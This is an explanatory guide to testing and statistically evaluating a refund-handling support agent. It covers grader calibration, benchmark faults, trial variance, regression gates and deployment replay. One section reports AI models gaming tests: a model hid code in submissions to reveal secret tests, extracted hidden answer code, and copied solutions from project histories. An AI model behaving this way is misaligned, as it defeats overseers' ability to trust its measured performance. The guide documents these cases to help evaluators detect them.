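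A grader's accuracy also depends on what it reads and what it is asked to do with it. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A model with 14 billion parameters that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean runs just as often because their text was identical, so it had detected nothing. When the same model had to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. Faults in real transcripts are probably less tidy, but the experiment shows that a grader's catch rate is informative only alongside its false-alarm rate on comparable good runs.

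Some evidence isn't in the transcript. *VeriCUA* (2026) studied agents that operate phones and desktop computers. A vision model used as the grader passed 15.4% of failed phone tasks and 27.9% of failed desktop tasks. A grader that inspected the application directly, and could decline to decide, reduced these rates to 7.7% and 13.9%, but it reached a decision on only about 80% of runs. Side effects are especially hard for a model to judge. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a GPT-4o mini grader reported unwanted side effects in many web-agent runs, but only about 7% of those reports were correct. That model is old, but the shop doesn't need any model to check for side effects when code can compare the records before and after the run.

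To check the wording of its replies, the shop should therefore give the model grader the expected outcome, the final records and one narrow question at a time, and ask it to quote the sentence its answer depends on. Anthropic also recommends letting the grader answer "Unknown", so that it doesn't have to give an unsupported verdict. A person can grade the cases marked "Unknown".

### Calibrating a grader and correcting its pass rate

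To calibrate a model grader, the shop asks a person who knows the policy to label a sample of transcripts as right or wrong without seeing the model's verdicts. The shop then calculates the share of right transcripts that the model passes and the share of wrong ones that it passes. It needs both figures because overall agreement can be high even for a grader that approves everything. Someone then reads each transcript on which the person and the model disagree. Often the instructions to the grader turn out to be vague, or the shop has never decided what it wants. After rewording the instructions, the shop has to measure again on newly labelled transcripts, because it adjusted the grader to fit the old ones.

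Once the shop knows these two shares, it can correct the grader's pass rate. Let *a* be the share of right outputs that the grader passes, *b* the share of wrong outputs that it passes, *r* the pass rate that it reports, and *t* the true share of right outputs. Passes come from both kinds of output, so

*r* = *ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*,

and therefore

*t* = (*r* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

If the grader passes 98% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones, and reports a pass rate of 94%, then the true share of right outputs, *t*, is (0.94 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50), or about 92%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 917 would be right. The grader would pass about 899 of those and about 41 of the 83 wrong ones, for a total of 940. At 1,000 refunds a week, the shop should therefore expect about 83 wrong ones, rather than the 60 implied by the reported pass rate.

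*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, which statisticians developed in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. Without it, if a grader passes 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, its pass rate overstates the accuracy of an agent that is right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of one that is right more often.

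The corrected figure is uncertain because *a* and *b* are themselves estimates. If the 94% comes from 500 test outputs, and a person has labelled 100 right outputs and 50 wrong ones for the calibration, Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 85% to 100%. Labelling another 300 right outputs narrows it to between 85% and 97%, if the grader still passes 98% of them. The extra labels help because most of the outputs being graded are right, so even a small error in *a* changes the corrected figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide which kind to collect more of.

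Some graders are too inaccurate for their pass rates to be usefully corrected. Im's figures imply that the GPT-4.1-mini grader in the main experiment passed about 97% of right runs and 92% of wrong ones. It would have reported a pass rate of about 95% when people judged only 57% of the runs right. Because *a* and *b* are so close together, a change of one point in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by more than 20 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy would have reported about 57%, almost exactly right, even though it misjudged a quarter of the runs. Its wrong passes and wrong failures happened to cancel out, which might not happen with another agent.

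*Bias and Uncertainty* also points out that reusing a calibration for a different model assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same. If the old version of the agent made crude mistakes with amounts and the new one makes subtle mistakes about policy, the grader may pass far more of the new mistakes. The shop should repeat the calibration whenever it changes the agent's model or the grader's model or instructions. The correction applies only to the rate, not to individual refunds.

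### Broken tests

Even a calibrated grader can give wrong scores if the test is flawed. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After these problems were fixed and the model was run with less restrictive software around it, it scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the gain came from the software change rather than the fixes.

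Careful review beforehand doesn't always prevent this. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks taken from real projects, each of which three software engineers had independently reviewed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed, and that 59.4% of those tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow. One of them imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used any other name failed. In 18.8% of the 138, the tests were too wide. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

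OpenAI audited only tasks that the model found hard, so the 59.4% applies only to those. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. OpenAI also found that the models it examined had seen some of the problems in training and could recite the original fix or details of the task. The shop's private tickets are less likely to have this problem, unless a developer pastes a few of them into the agent's instructions as examples.

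OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tasks had tests that were too lenient and passed incomplete fixes. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in only 4.1%, so a team that has a model review its tests may underestimate how often they pass incomplete work.

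The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score passed at least a third of the broken ones, either because the tests were lenient or because the model guessed or remembered what they required. Broken tests can therefore raise a score as well as lower it.

The airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, are much like the shop's tickets, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists several faults in them. In one task, the date of birth in the answer key didn't match the one the tool returned. In another, a tool for cabin upgrades changed only the price. To pass others, the agent had to cancel bookings against the stated policy.

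### Gamed graders

An agent can also exploit a fault in a test, with or without anything like an intention to. Buleandra found that a newer model scored nine points higher than its predecessor on a data analysis test. He was about to report the gain to Anthropic's researchers when he read the transcripts. The newer model tended to add a LIMIT clause, which caps the number of rows a database query returns, and so happened to avoid a defect in the test software. Once he repaired the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

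Other cases are harder to put down to luck. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

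| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same runs, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR also notes that how the task and instructions are worded can affect how often a model cheats. The shop should state what is off limits, decide before the test how it will score a violation, and report violations separately, since an agent that reads the answer key in a test may look for shortcuts in live work too.

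Cheating can go unnoticed for a while even on a widely used test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

### Reading the transcripts

In most of these examples, somebody found the fault by looking at individual runs, because the totals did not show it. The score of Buleandra's model had risen nine points, as it would have if the model had improved. Im's shortened records looked like those of an agent that had become less successful. Anthropic's rule is not to take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts behind it.

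With 40 cases at five minutes each, a person can read one trial of each case in under three and a half hours. When there are too many trials to read, the shop should start with the failures and with any case whose grade changed between versions. It should also read a sample of the passes, because lenient graders and cheating don't show up among the failures. For longer runs, a model can summarise the transcript or line up two runs at the point where they diverge, but a person who knows the shop's policy should decide what the difference means.

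For each failure, the reviewer decides whether the agent, the case, the grader or the environment caused it. If the agent issued no refund because the simulated payment service timed out, the environment is at fault, and blaming the agent would send the developers to fix the wrong thing. A case that the agent fails in every one of many trials is especially suspect. Anthropic finds that with the best models, this usually means the case is broken.

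Repairing a case or a grader changes what the score measures. If the old version of the agent scored 85% with the faulty grader and the new version scores 91% with the repaired one, the shop can't tell whether the agent has improved. It has to grade the old version again. If only the grader has changed, the shop can use the stored transcripts and final records, but if the repair affected the ticket or the environment, it has to run new trials.

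## Deciding how many trials are enough and testing for regressions

The shop runs its agent once on each of its 40 test cases, and 38 pass. A developer then shortens the agent's instructions, and on the next run 36 pass. The shorter instructions may have caused the drop, but two runs of the same version could easily differ by two cases. To tell which happened, the shop needs to know how much the score varies between runs of the same version.

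### Why the same ticket gives different results

A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has assigned. On the lamp ticket, one run may start by looking up the order and another by reading the refund policy, and from then on the model continues from different text in each run.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between repeated runs on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two sets of agent software and ran each combination ten times at each of two temperatures. (Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable token.) The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

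Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied no less at temperature zero than at higher temperatures, although a model at temperature zero always takes the most probable token and should in theory produce the same run every time. Runs can differ because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on details such as how the provider's servers group requests. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in rounding can change which one the model picks.

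Lowering the temperature can also change how well the agent performs. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same agent software. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against adjusting the temperature just to get steadier scores. The shop should test at the setting its customers will get.

A single run can be a badly misleading measure of how well an agent does a task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in its first run and 0.10 in its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Someone who ran each model once could have ranked either first.

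### At least once, or every time

Anthropic's guide describes two measures for agents that vary. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If an agent gets a case right 75% of the time, then over three trials

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%, and pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%.

A programmer who can discard bad attempts may care mostly about pass@k. Pass^k is more relevant to the shop because it can't take back a refund it has paid. If three customers write in with the same complaint, all three get the right refund only 42% of the time.

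That multiplication works for one case, but not for the average of a suite. Suppose the agent always passes one case and passes another half the time. Its average is 75%, but its pass^3 is the average of 100% and 12.5%, which is 56%. The difference can be large with real agents. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per trial on one set of agent software. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved 0.5% of them in all five of five trials. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 15.5%, because it could solve some tasks nearly every time. Its pass@5 was 52.9%, whereas equally hard tasks would have given 88%.

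To estimate pass^k from *m* trials of a case, *c* of them successful, the shop can work out what share of all possible groups of *k* trials contains only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If 8 of 10 trials pass, there are 56 all-passing groups of three out of 120, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%. The suite's pass^k is the average over its cases.

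### What a clean run supports

Suppose the agent passes every trial. Its real failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure can easily stay out of a short test. If the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

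Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A clean run of the shop's 40 cases would therefore support only "under 7.2%", which at 1,000 refunds a week could still mean 72 wrong ones. The shop needs about 300 clean trials before it can claim "under 1%", and about 3,000 for "under 0.1%". One failure raises the price. With a single failure, it takes about 473 trials to support "under 1%". (How low the rate has to be depends on what the agent is allowed to do.)

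The bound also assumes that the trials resemble live work and that the grader detects failures. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles.

### Repeats are not new cases

The shop might try to reach 1,000 trials by running 50 cases 20 times each. This takes much less work than writing 1,000 cases, but it yields far less information, because 20 runs of the lamp ticket mostly show how the agent handles that one ticket.

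Miller splits the uncertainty in a score into two parts. One comes from the choice of cases, since another 50 tickets might have been harder. The other comes from the agent's randomness on each case. Running every case *K* times divides the second part by *K* but doesn't change the first.

The within-case correlation, *ρ*, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between cases. If *ρ* is 0, a repeat is as informative as a new case, and if it is 1, a repeat adds nothing. For *n* cases with *K* runs each, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information is

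*nK* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*).

With 50 cases, 20 runs and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000 / 10.5, or about 95.

| Cases × runs | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials, *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 × 2 | 100 | 67 |
| 50 × 5 | 250 | 83 |
| 50 × 20 | 1,000 | 95 |
| 200 × 5 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

However often the shop repeats the 50 cases, it can't get more information than 100 independent trials would give. If it treated the 1,000 trials as independent, it would calculate a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way for a 95% pass rate, when the correct margin is about 4.4. To avoid this mistake, Miller recommends averaging the runs of each case, then calculating the standard error from the 50 averages.

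Different cases can also be near-copies of each other. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled once he accounted for questions that shared a passage. If the shop wrote ten versions of the lamp ticket, it would have the same problem and should count those ten as one group.

When all 1,000 trials on a set of 50 cases pass, it is safer to apply the rule of three to the 50 cases, which supports a failure rate "under 6%", than to the 1,000 trials, which would give "under 0.3%". Suppose the agent always fails on gift orders, which make up 2% of live tickets. A random set of 50 cases has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of containing no gift orders, in which case the agent can pass every trial and still get one refund in 50 wrong. The results also can't be used to estimate *ρ* when every trial passes, because they don't vary.

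Running cases repeatedly is the only way to find those on which the agent is unreliable. If it fails a case one time in ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Measuring the failure rate takes more runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) ran each question 64 times and still found wide confidence intervals for individual questions. For a question that an agent gets right half the time, 64 runs give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

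### Changes that call for another test

All of these results describe one version of the agent. The shop should test again when it changes any of the following:

- the model, or a setting such as the temperature
- the instructions, including the text of the refund policy
- a tool, its description, or the data it returns
- a schema or a pre-action check, including the messages the agent gets when a check refuses an action

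*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a similar list that also includes changes to how a system searches its documents and major updates to those documents. It recommends comparing each new version with the old one for broken requirements, such as a new factual error or a weakened refusal, rather than for differences in wording, which will occur anyway.

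The model's provider may also change the model without telling the shop. Tests that run only when the shop changes something will miss this, so the shop also needs to run its cases on a schedule. Anthropic's training material for developers includes a run on every change to the agent's configuration and another at 2 a.m. every night. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an agent whose accuracy at routing support tickets drops from 93% to 71% after a silent update. The paper gives no source for those figures, so they illustrate the risk but don't show how often it happens.

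### Capability suites and regression suites

Anthropic's guide recommends keeping two kinds of test suite. A capability suite contains tasks the agent still struggles with, so it starts with a low pass rate and gives developers something to improve. A regression suite contains tasks the agent already does well, so its pass rate should stay near 100%, and a drop suggests something has broken.

Cases move from the first suite to the second once the agent handles them reliably. Suppose the agent gets only half of the shop's partial-damage tickets right. The developers improve the agent until it passes nearly all of them, and the shop then moves those tickets to the regression suite to check that the agent keeps passing them. Mistakes from live use can go straight into the regression suite. In Anthropic's training material, the team responsible for an incident writes a test case for it, which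 stays in the suite permanently.

The shop shouldn't promote a case just because it passed a few times. An agent that gets a case right 80% of the time has a 33% chance of passing five times in a row, so some cases promoted on that evidence will soon fail even if nobody has changed the agent. The shop can avoid this by running new trials after deciding to promote a case and using only those as the baseline.

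It also has to decide how finely to break down the results. Individual cases are noisy, but the overall score can hide a serious fault. In the earlier test of 1,000 tickets, the agent failed 21 of the 100 about partial damage and 9 of the rest. If a new version fails 41 of those 100 and still fails 9 of the rest, the overall failure rate rises only from 3% to 5%. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an earlier proposal to track regressions by slices, which are groups of related cases on which a model should perform about equally well.

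More slices mean more false alarms. If the shop tests 20 independent slices, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Bhardwaj uses, deals with this by demanding stronger evidence. With 20 slices, the one that looks worst counts as a regression only if its p-value is at most 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the versions were really equally good.)

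Huo and colleagues point out that there is no standard measure of whether a suite covers enough. Bhardwaj suggests testing its coverage by deliberately breaking the agent. For example, the shop could delete the policy's sentence about accidents after delivery and run the suite. If the case about the cat still passes every time, the suite wouldn't detect a developer deleting that sentence by mistake.

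### Comparing two versions

Suppose the old version passes 95% of tickets and the new one only 90%. If the shop tests the versions on separate random samples of tickets, the number it needs for each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The last term is the square of the difference, so small regressions take many tickets to detect. A fall from 95% to 94% would take about 8,200 tickets per version.

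The shop can manage with fewer if both versions handle the same tickets. Miller calls this a free improvement, because hard tickets tend to be hard for both versions and that part of the variation cancels out. Say the shop has expanded its suite to 200 cases and runs both versions once on each:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 176 | 14 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 6 |

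The pass rate falls from 95% to 90%. The two versions get the same result on 182 cases, so those cases favour neither. Of the 18 that changed, 14 went from pass to fail. If the versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 14 heads in 18 tosses is 4,048 / 262,144, or 1.5%. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.03. This is the exact McNemar test. An unpaired test on the same totals gives about 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

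If results change in these proportions, the shop would need about 280 cases, instead of 430 tickets per version, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The 40 cases from the start of this section give almost no evidence either way. If three of them newly failed and one newly passed, the p-value would be 0.63.

Even if the result is significant, some of the 14 cases may not have regressed. An agent that is right 90% of the time on a case will pass one of two runs and fail the other 18% of the time, even if nothing has changed. To find the cases that got worse, the shop has to rerun all 14 with both versions. If it reran only the new version's failures, some would pass by chance, and the new version would look better than it is.

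Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, used a paired design to measure an improvement, running five program-repair agents on the same 300 software issues with and without an automatic diagnosis of each bug. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the diagnosis raised the share of issues resolved from 48.5% to 70.9%. For each issue the agents solved only without the diagnosis, they solved about 11 only with it. When the researchers repeated the runs, every run with the diagnosis beat every run without it by a significant margin. Giving the agents the diagnosis of a different bug made little difference, so the gain came from the content and not merely from a longer prompt. The randomness of individual runs hardly matters with an effect that large, but a two-point fall would be harder to detect.

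### Stopping early

The shop can save trials by checking the results as they arrive, provided it sets the stopping rule beforehand. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, is a standard rule for this. If the shop instead ran an ordinary test after every trial and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, it would raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time.

Suppose the shop wants to distinguish a failure rate of 5%, which it would accept, from one of 10%, which it wouldn't, with at most about a 5% chance of error either way. It keeps a running ratio of how probable the results are under 10% to how probable they are under 5%:

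1. The ratio starts at 1.
2. After each pass, the shop multiplies it by 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.947.
3. After each failure, the shop multiplies it by 0.10 / 0.05, which is 2.
4. If the ratio falls to 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19, the shop accepts the version. If it rises to 19, the shop rejects it. Otherwise, it runs another trial.

The shop can accept after 55 straight passes, because 0.947 to the power of 55 is just below 1/19. Each failure adds about 13 to the number of passes needed to accept, and the shop can reject if the first five trials all fail.

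The test takes an average of about 160 trials if the failure rate is 5% and about 130 if it is 10%, compared with about 290 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. It takes longest when the failure rate is about 7%, so the shop should set a maximum number of trials and decide what to do if the test reaches it. The trials should also come from different cases in random order, because 55 passes on the lamp ticket alone wouldn't justify acceptance.

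Accepting a version this way means only that a 5% failure rate fits the results much better than a 10% rate does. With 95% confidence, 55 trials without a failure show that the rate is under 5.3% (the rule of three approximates this bound as 3/55), but they are too few to show that it is under 1%.

### AgentAssay's claimed savings

Bhardwaj built AgentAssay, an open-source tool, around methods like these to reduce the cost of testing. Bhardwaj estimates that testing 50 scenarios 100 times each with an expensive agent, at $5 to $15 a run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for every regression check. Simple agents cost far less to test. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each.

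The tool calculates a confidence interval for the pass rate. It reports a pass if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, a failure if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For example, if the required rate is 85% and the observed rate is 90%, 50 trials give an interval of about 79% to 96%, which is inconclusive. The result is still inconclusive with 100 trials, but with 200 the lower end of the interval just reaches 85% and the version passes.

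AgentAssay uses sequential testing and behavioural fingerprints to reduce the number of trials. A fingerprint summarises a run in 14 numbers that describe features such as the tools the agent used, the number of steps it took, and the length of its output. AgentAssay then tests whether the average fingerprint has shifted, which can reveal a change even when the pass rate hasn't moved. It can also reuse stored transcripts instead of running the agent again.

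| Method | Live trials per check | Claimed saving | Claimed detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 100 | – | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | 78% | 0% |
| Sequential test and fingerprints | 20 | 80% | 86% |
| All methods, with stored transcripts | 0 | 100% | 94% |

Every agent in this experiment passed every trial, so there was no fall in the pass rate to detect, and the 0% in the first two rows doesn't reveal a weakness in pass-or-fail tests. The saving was almost identical everywhere because a sequential test always stops at the same early point when nothing fails. An agent that fails occasionally would need more trials.

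The fingerprints detected differences in behaviour, but Bhardwaj hadn't planted any known regressions and describes experiments that do so as in preparation. Without them, we can't tell how many of the detected differences would matter to a customer. Bhardwaj also reports two detection rates for the same method, 86% in one place and 79% in another. The 100% saving comes from stored transcripts, but a version that has never run has none, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that a new version needs live trials.

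AgentAssay's rule for reporting regressions has a flaw that more trials wouldn't fix. The tool reports a regression only if the measured fall is statistically significant and at least as large as the smallest fall the user cares about. Suppose that minimum is five points and the real fall is exactly five. The measured fall will be smaller than five about half the time, so the tool will report the regression only about half the time. According to Bhardwaj's theorem, it should do so at whatever detection rate the user chose, such as 90%. Many of the missed regressions would still go to a person for review because the tool would label them "inconclusive".

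*AgentAssay* is a technical report by a single researcher, and nobody seems to have replicated it independently. The three verdicts and the sequential test are based on established statistics, so the shop can use them without accepting the claimed savings.

### Cases with no single right answer

The customer's original lamp ticket has several defensible answers, but the shop can still use it to test how the agent's answers relate to one another. Huo and colleagues suggest two methods from ordinary software testing.

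A property-based test checks a rule that must hold for every input by generating many inputs and looking for one that breaks it. One such rule is that the agent must never refund more than the customer paid for an order. Software can create hundreds of orders with unusual quantities, discounts and earlier refunds, and check the ledger after each.

A metamorphic test changes the input in a way that has a predictable effect on the answer:

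- Changing the customer's name shouldn't change the decision.
- Adding a sentence about how well the lamp matched her curtains shouldn't change it either.
- If the lamp costs $30 instead of $42, a refund for one lamp should fall to $30.
- If the cat broke the lamp, a refund should become a refusal.
- If the customer sends the same ticket twice, the agent shouldn't pay twice.

The agent's answers vary from run to run anyway, so one different answer proves little, and the shop has to compare rates. Suppose the agent offers a refund in 18 of 20 runs under one name and 9 of 20 under another. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the shop has found a fault without deciding which answer was right. Bhardwaj proposes using such tests for regressions as well, by checking whether a new version breaks the relation more often than the old one.

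These tests can reveal faults, but passing them doesn't show that the agent is right. An agent that refunds everyone the full price of the damaged item, regardless of who broke it, would pass the first three tests in the list. The shop also has to choose its relations carefully, because a different decision might be correct if the added sentence mentioned that the customer had already thrown the lamp away.

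### A gate for changes

Continuous integration is software that runs tests automatically whenever a developer proposes a change. If the shop requires those tests to succeed before the change goes in, they form a gate. For the refund agent, it could work like this:

1. A developer proposes a change to the instructions, a tool, a schema or the model.
2. The software sets up the test environment with the changed agent and restores the starting records for every case.
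3. It runs the tests of ordinary code, which give the same result every time. All of them have to pass.
4. It runs the changed agent on the 200 cases and compares the results, case by case, with those of the version in use.
5. It approves the change, blocks it, or refers it to a person.

Recorded incidents can supply tests for step 3. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records an agent's run, then replays part of it from the record while running the rest live with new code. The shop could replay the agent's mistaken $84 call exactly and confirm that a new check stops it. In the paper's benchmark, the tests for all six incidents failed on faulty code and passed on repaired code and harmless changes. The benchmark is small and uses simulated model calls. Because the method tests the code around the model, it can't show whether a different model would make the same mistake.

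In step 5, the shop shouldn't approve a change just because the McNemar test found no significant fall. With 200 cases and changes in the proportions above, the test would miss a five-point fall about a third of the time. The shop should instead decide in advance how large a fall it can accept, and approve the change only if the confidence interval rules out a larger one. If five cases newly fail and five newly pass, the estimated change is zero, with a margin of about three points. That is good enough if the shop can accept a three-point fall, but not if its limit is one point.

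Bhardwaj's gate also sends inconclusive results to a person. But it lets users treat an inconclusive result as only a warning, which could let the change through if nobody reads it. The shop's gate should keep the old version in use until someone decides.

### How a gate stops working

Anthropic's example gate runs each case once and requires every one to pass, though Anthropic notes that a suite of 20 to 50 cases may have a lower threshold. This rule works only if the agent is extremely reliable. With 40 cases and a 98% chance of passing each, the whole suite passes 45% of the time, so the gate would block more than half of all changes, including harmless ones, and developers would soon look for ways around it.

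Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, and they usually treat this as a defect in the test. A flaky case for an agent may also come from a defect in the test environment, or it may mean that the agent gets, for example, one kind of refund wrong one time in ten. Deleting the case would then hide a real error, so someone should read the failed transcripts before removing the case from the suite.

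Developers may also rerun a failed suite until it passes. A version with a 60% chance of passing has a 94% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Similarly, an agent that gets a single case right half the time passes at least one of three trials 87.5% of the time. The developers think they are requiring success in all k trials (pass^k), but by rerunning they require only one success (pass@k). They should decide the number of trials beforehand and count them all. They can discard a run if they suspect a fault in the test environment, but they should apply the same rule to runs that passed.

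A threshold means little if the team chooses it after seeing the score. If the new version gets 91% and somebody then proposes a minimum of 90%, the team will approve whatever it already wanted to release. Comparing each version only with the one before it can also let quality decline gradually. A team that tolerates a two-point drop per release could go from 95% to 85% in five releases without blocking any of them, so it should also compare every new version with a fixed baseline.

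The suite's scores become less reliable as developers tune the agent to it. Suppose they test ten versions of the instructions on the 200 cases, and each version would pass 90% of live tickets. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 93% by luck alone. Rewriting the instructions every time a particular case fails also inflates the score, because the agent learns to handle that ticket but perhaps not similar ones. The shop can keep a second set of cases that the developers never see, use it only for the final decision on a release, and replace cases once their results have influenced the design.

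Anthropic's training material recommends adding new cases from live monitoring and comparing how many regressions the gate catches with how many appear in production. If customers keep finding faults that the suite missed, the team needs different cases more than extra trials of the existing ones.

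## Replaying real traffic before release and evaluating after it

An agent can pass every test case and still do badly at work, because real customers ask for things the case writers didn't think of. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, trained a model to turn a merchant's plain-English request into an automated workflow. On 300 hand-written test cases, the model did as well as the agent it was meant to replace. But when Shopify gave it 1% of live traffic, the share of its workflows that merchants switched on was 35% lower than for the old agent. Merchants had also asked it to edit existing workflows, set up emails, connect other companies' software and answer questions, none of which the test cases covered.

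Simulated customers can mislead in a similar way. DeVries (2026), in *Production is the New Prototype*, reports on a talk by Nick Ung of the ride-hailing company Lyft. Lyft tested an agent with a language model playing the rider and measured a success rate of 90%, but the agent performed poorly with real riders. The simulated riders were polite and patient and gave detailed answers, while real riders were impatient and answered in one or two words. Lyft narrowed the gap by training the simulator on real riders' words. The account is second-hand and gives no success rate for live use.

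Tests can predict how an agent will perform live. The delivery company DoorDash cut its support chatbot's hallucinations by 90% in simulated conversations and found that the improvement carried over to live ones. This may be because it had built the simulations from real support transcripts.

The shop can do the same with its own old tickets. In replay, the shop runs a candidate version on recorded inputs and grades its outputs without letting them take effect.

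### Simulating a deployment

The most thorough published test of replay comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used it to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT:

1. Sample. They draw recent conversations with the previous model at random, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
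2. Regenerate. The candidate writes the next reply.
3. Audit. Software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Freeze. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the grader's instructions for each one, so that nobody can adjust them later to fit the results.
5. Forecast. The share of new replies that the grader marks as misbehaviour is the forecast for live use.
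6. Check. After the release, the same graders run on live conversations with the new model.

The random sample in step 1 makes a forecast possible. If the shop replayed only tickets that had led to complaints, it might find faults, but it wouldn't learn how often they occur.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about what a tool returned. For technical reasons, they left out conversations with file attachments. A shop that did the same would exclude every ticket with a photo of a broken lamp, and its agent makes most of its mistakes on partial damage.

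### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. One uses hard prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already uses these prompts in its release tests. The other method assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's.

| Comparison | Replay | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 (hard prompts) |
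| Right direction, all changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 (hard prompts) |
| Closer to the real GPT-5.4 rate, large changes | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 (unchanged rates) |
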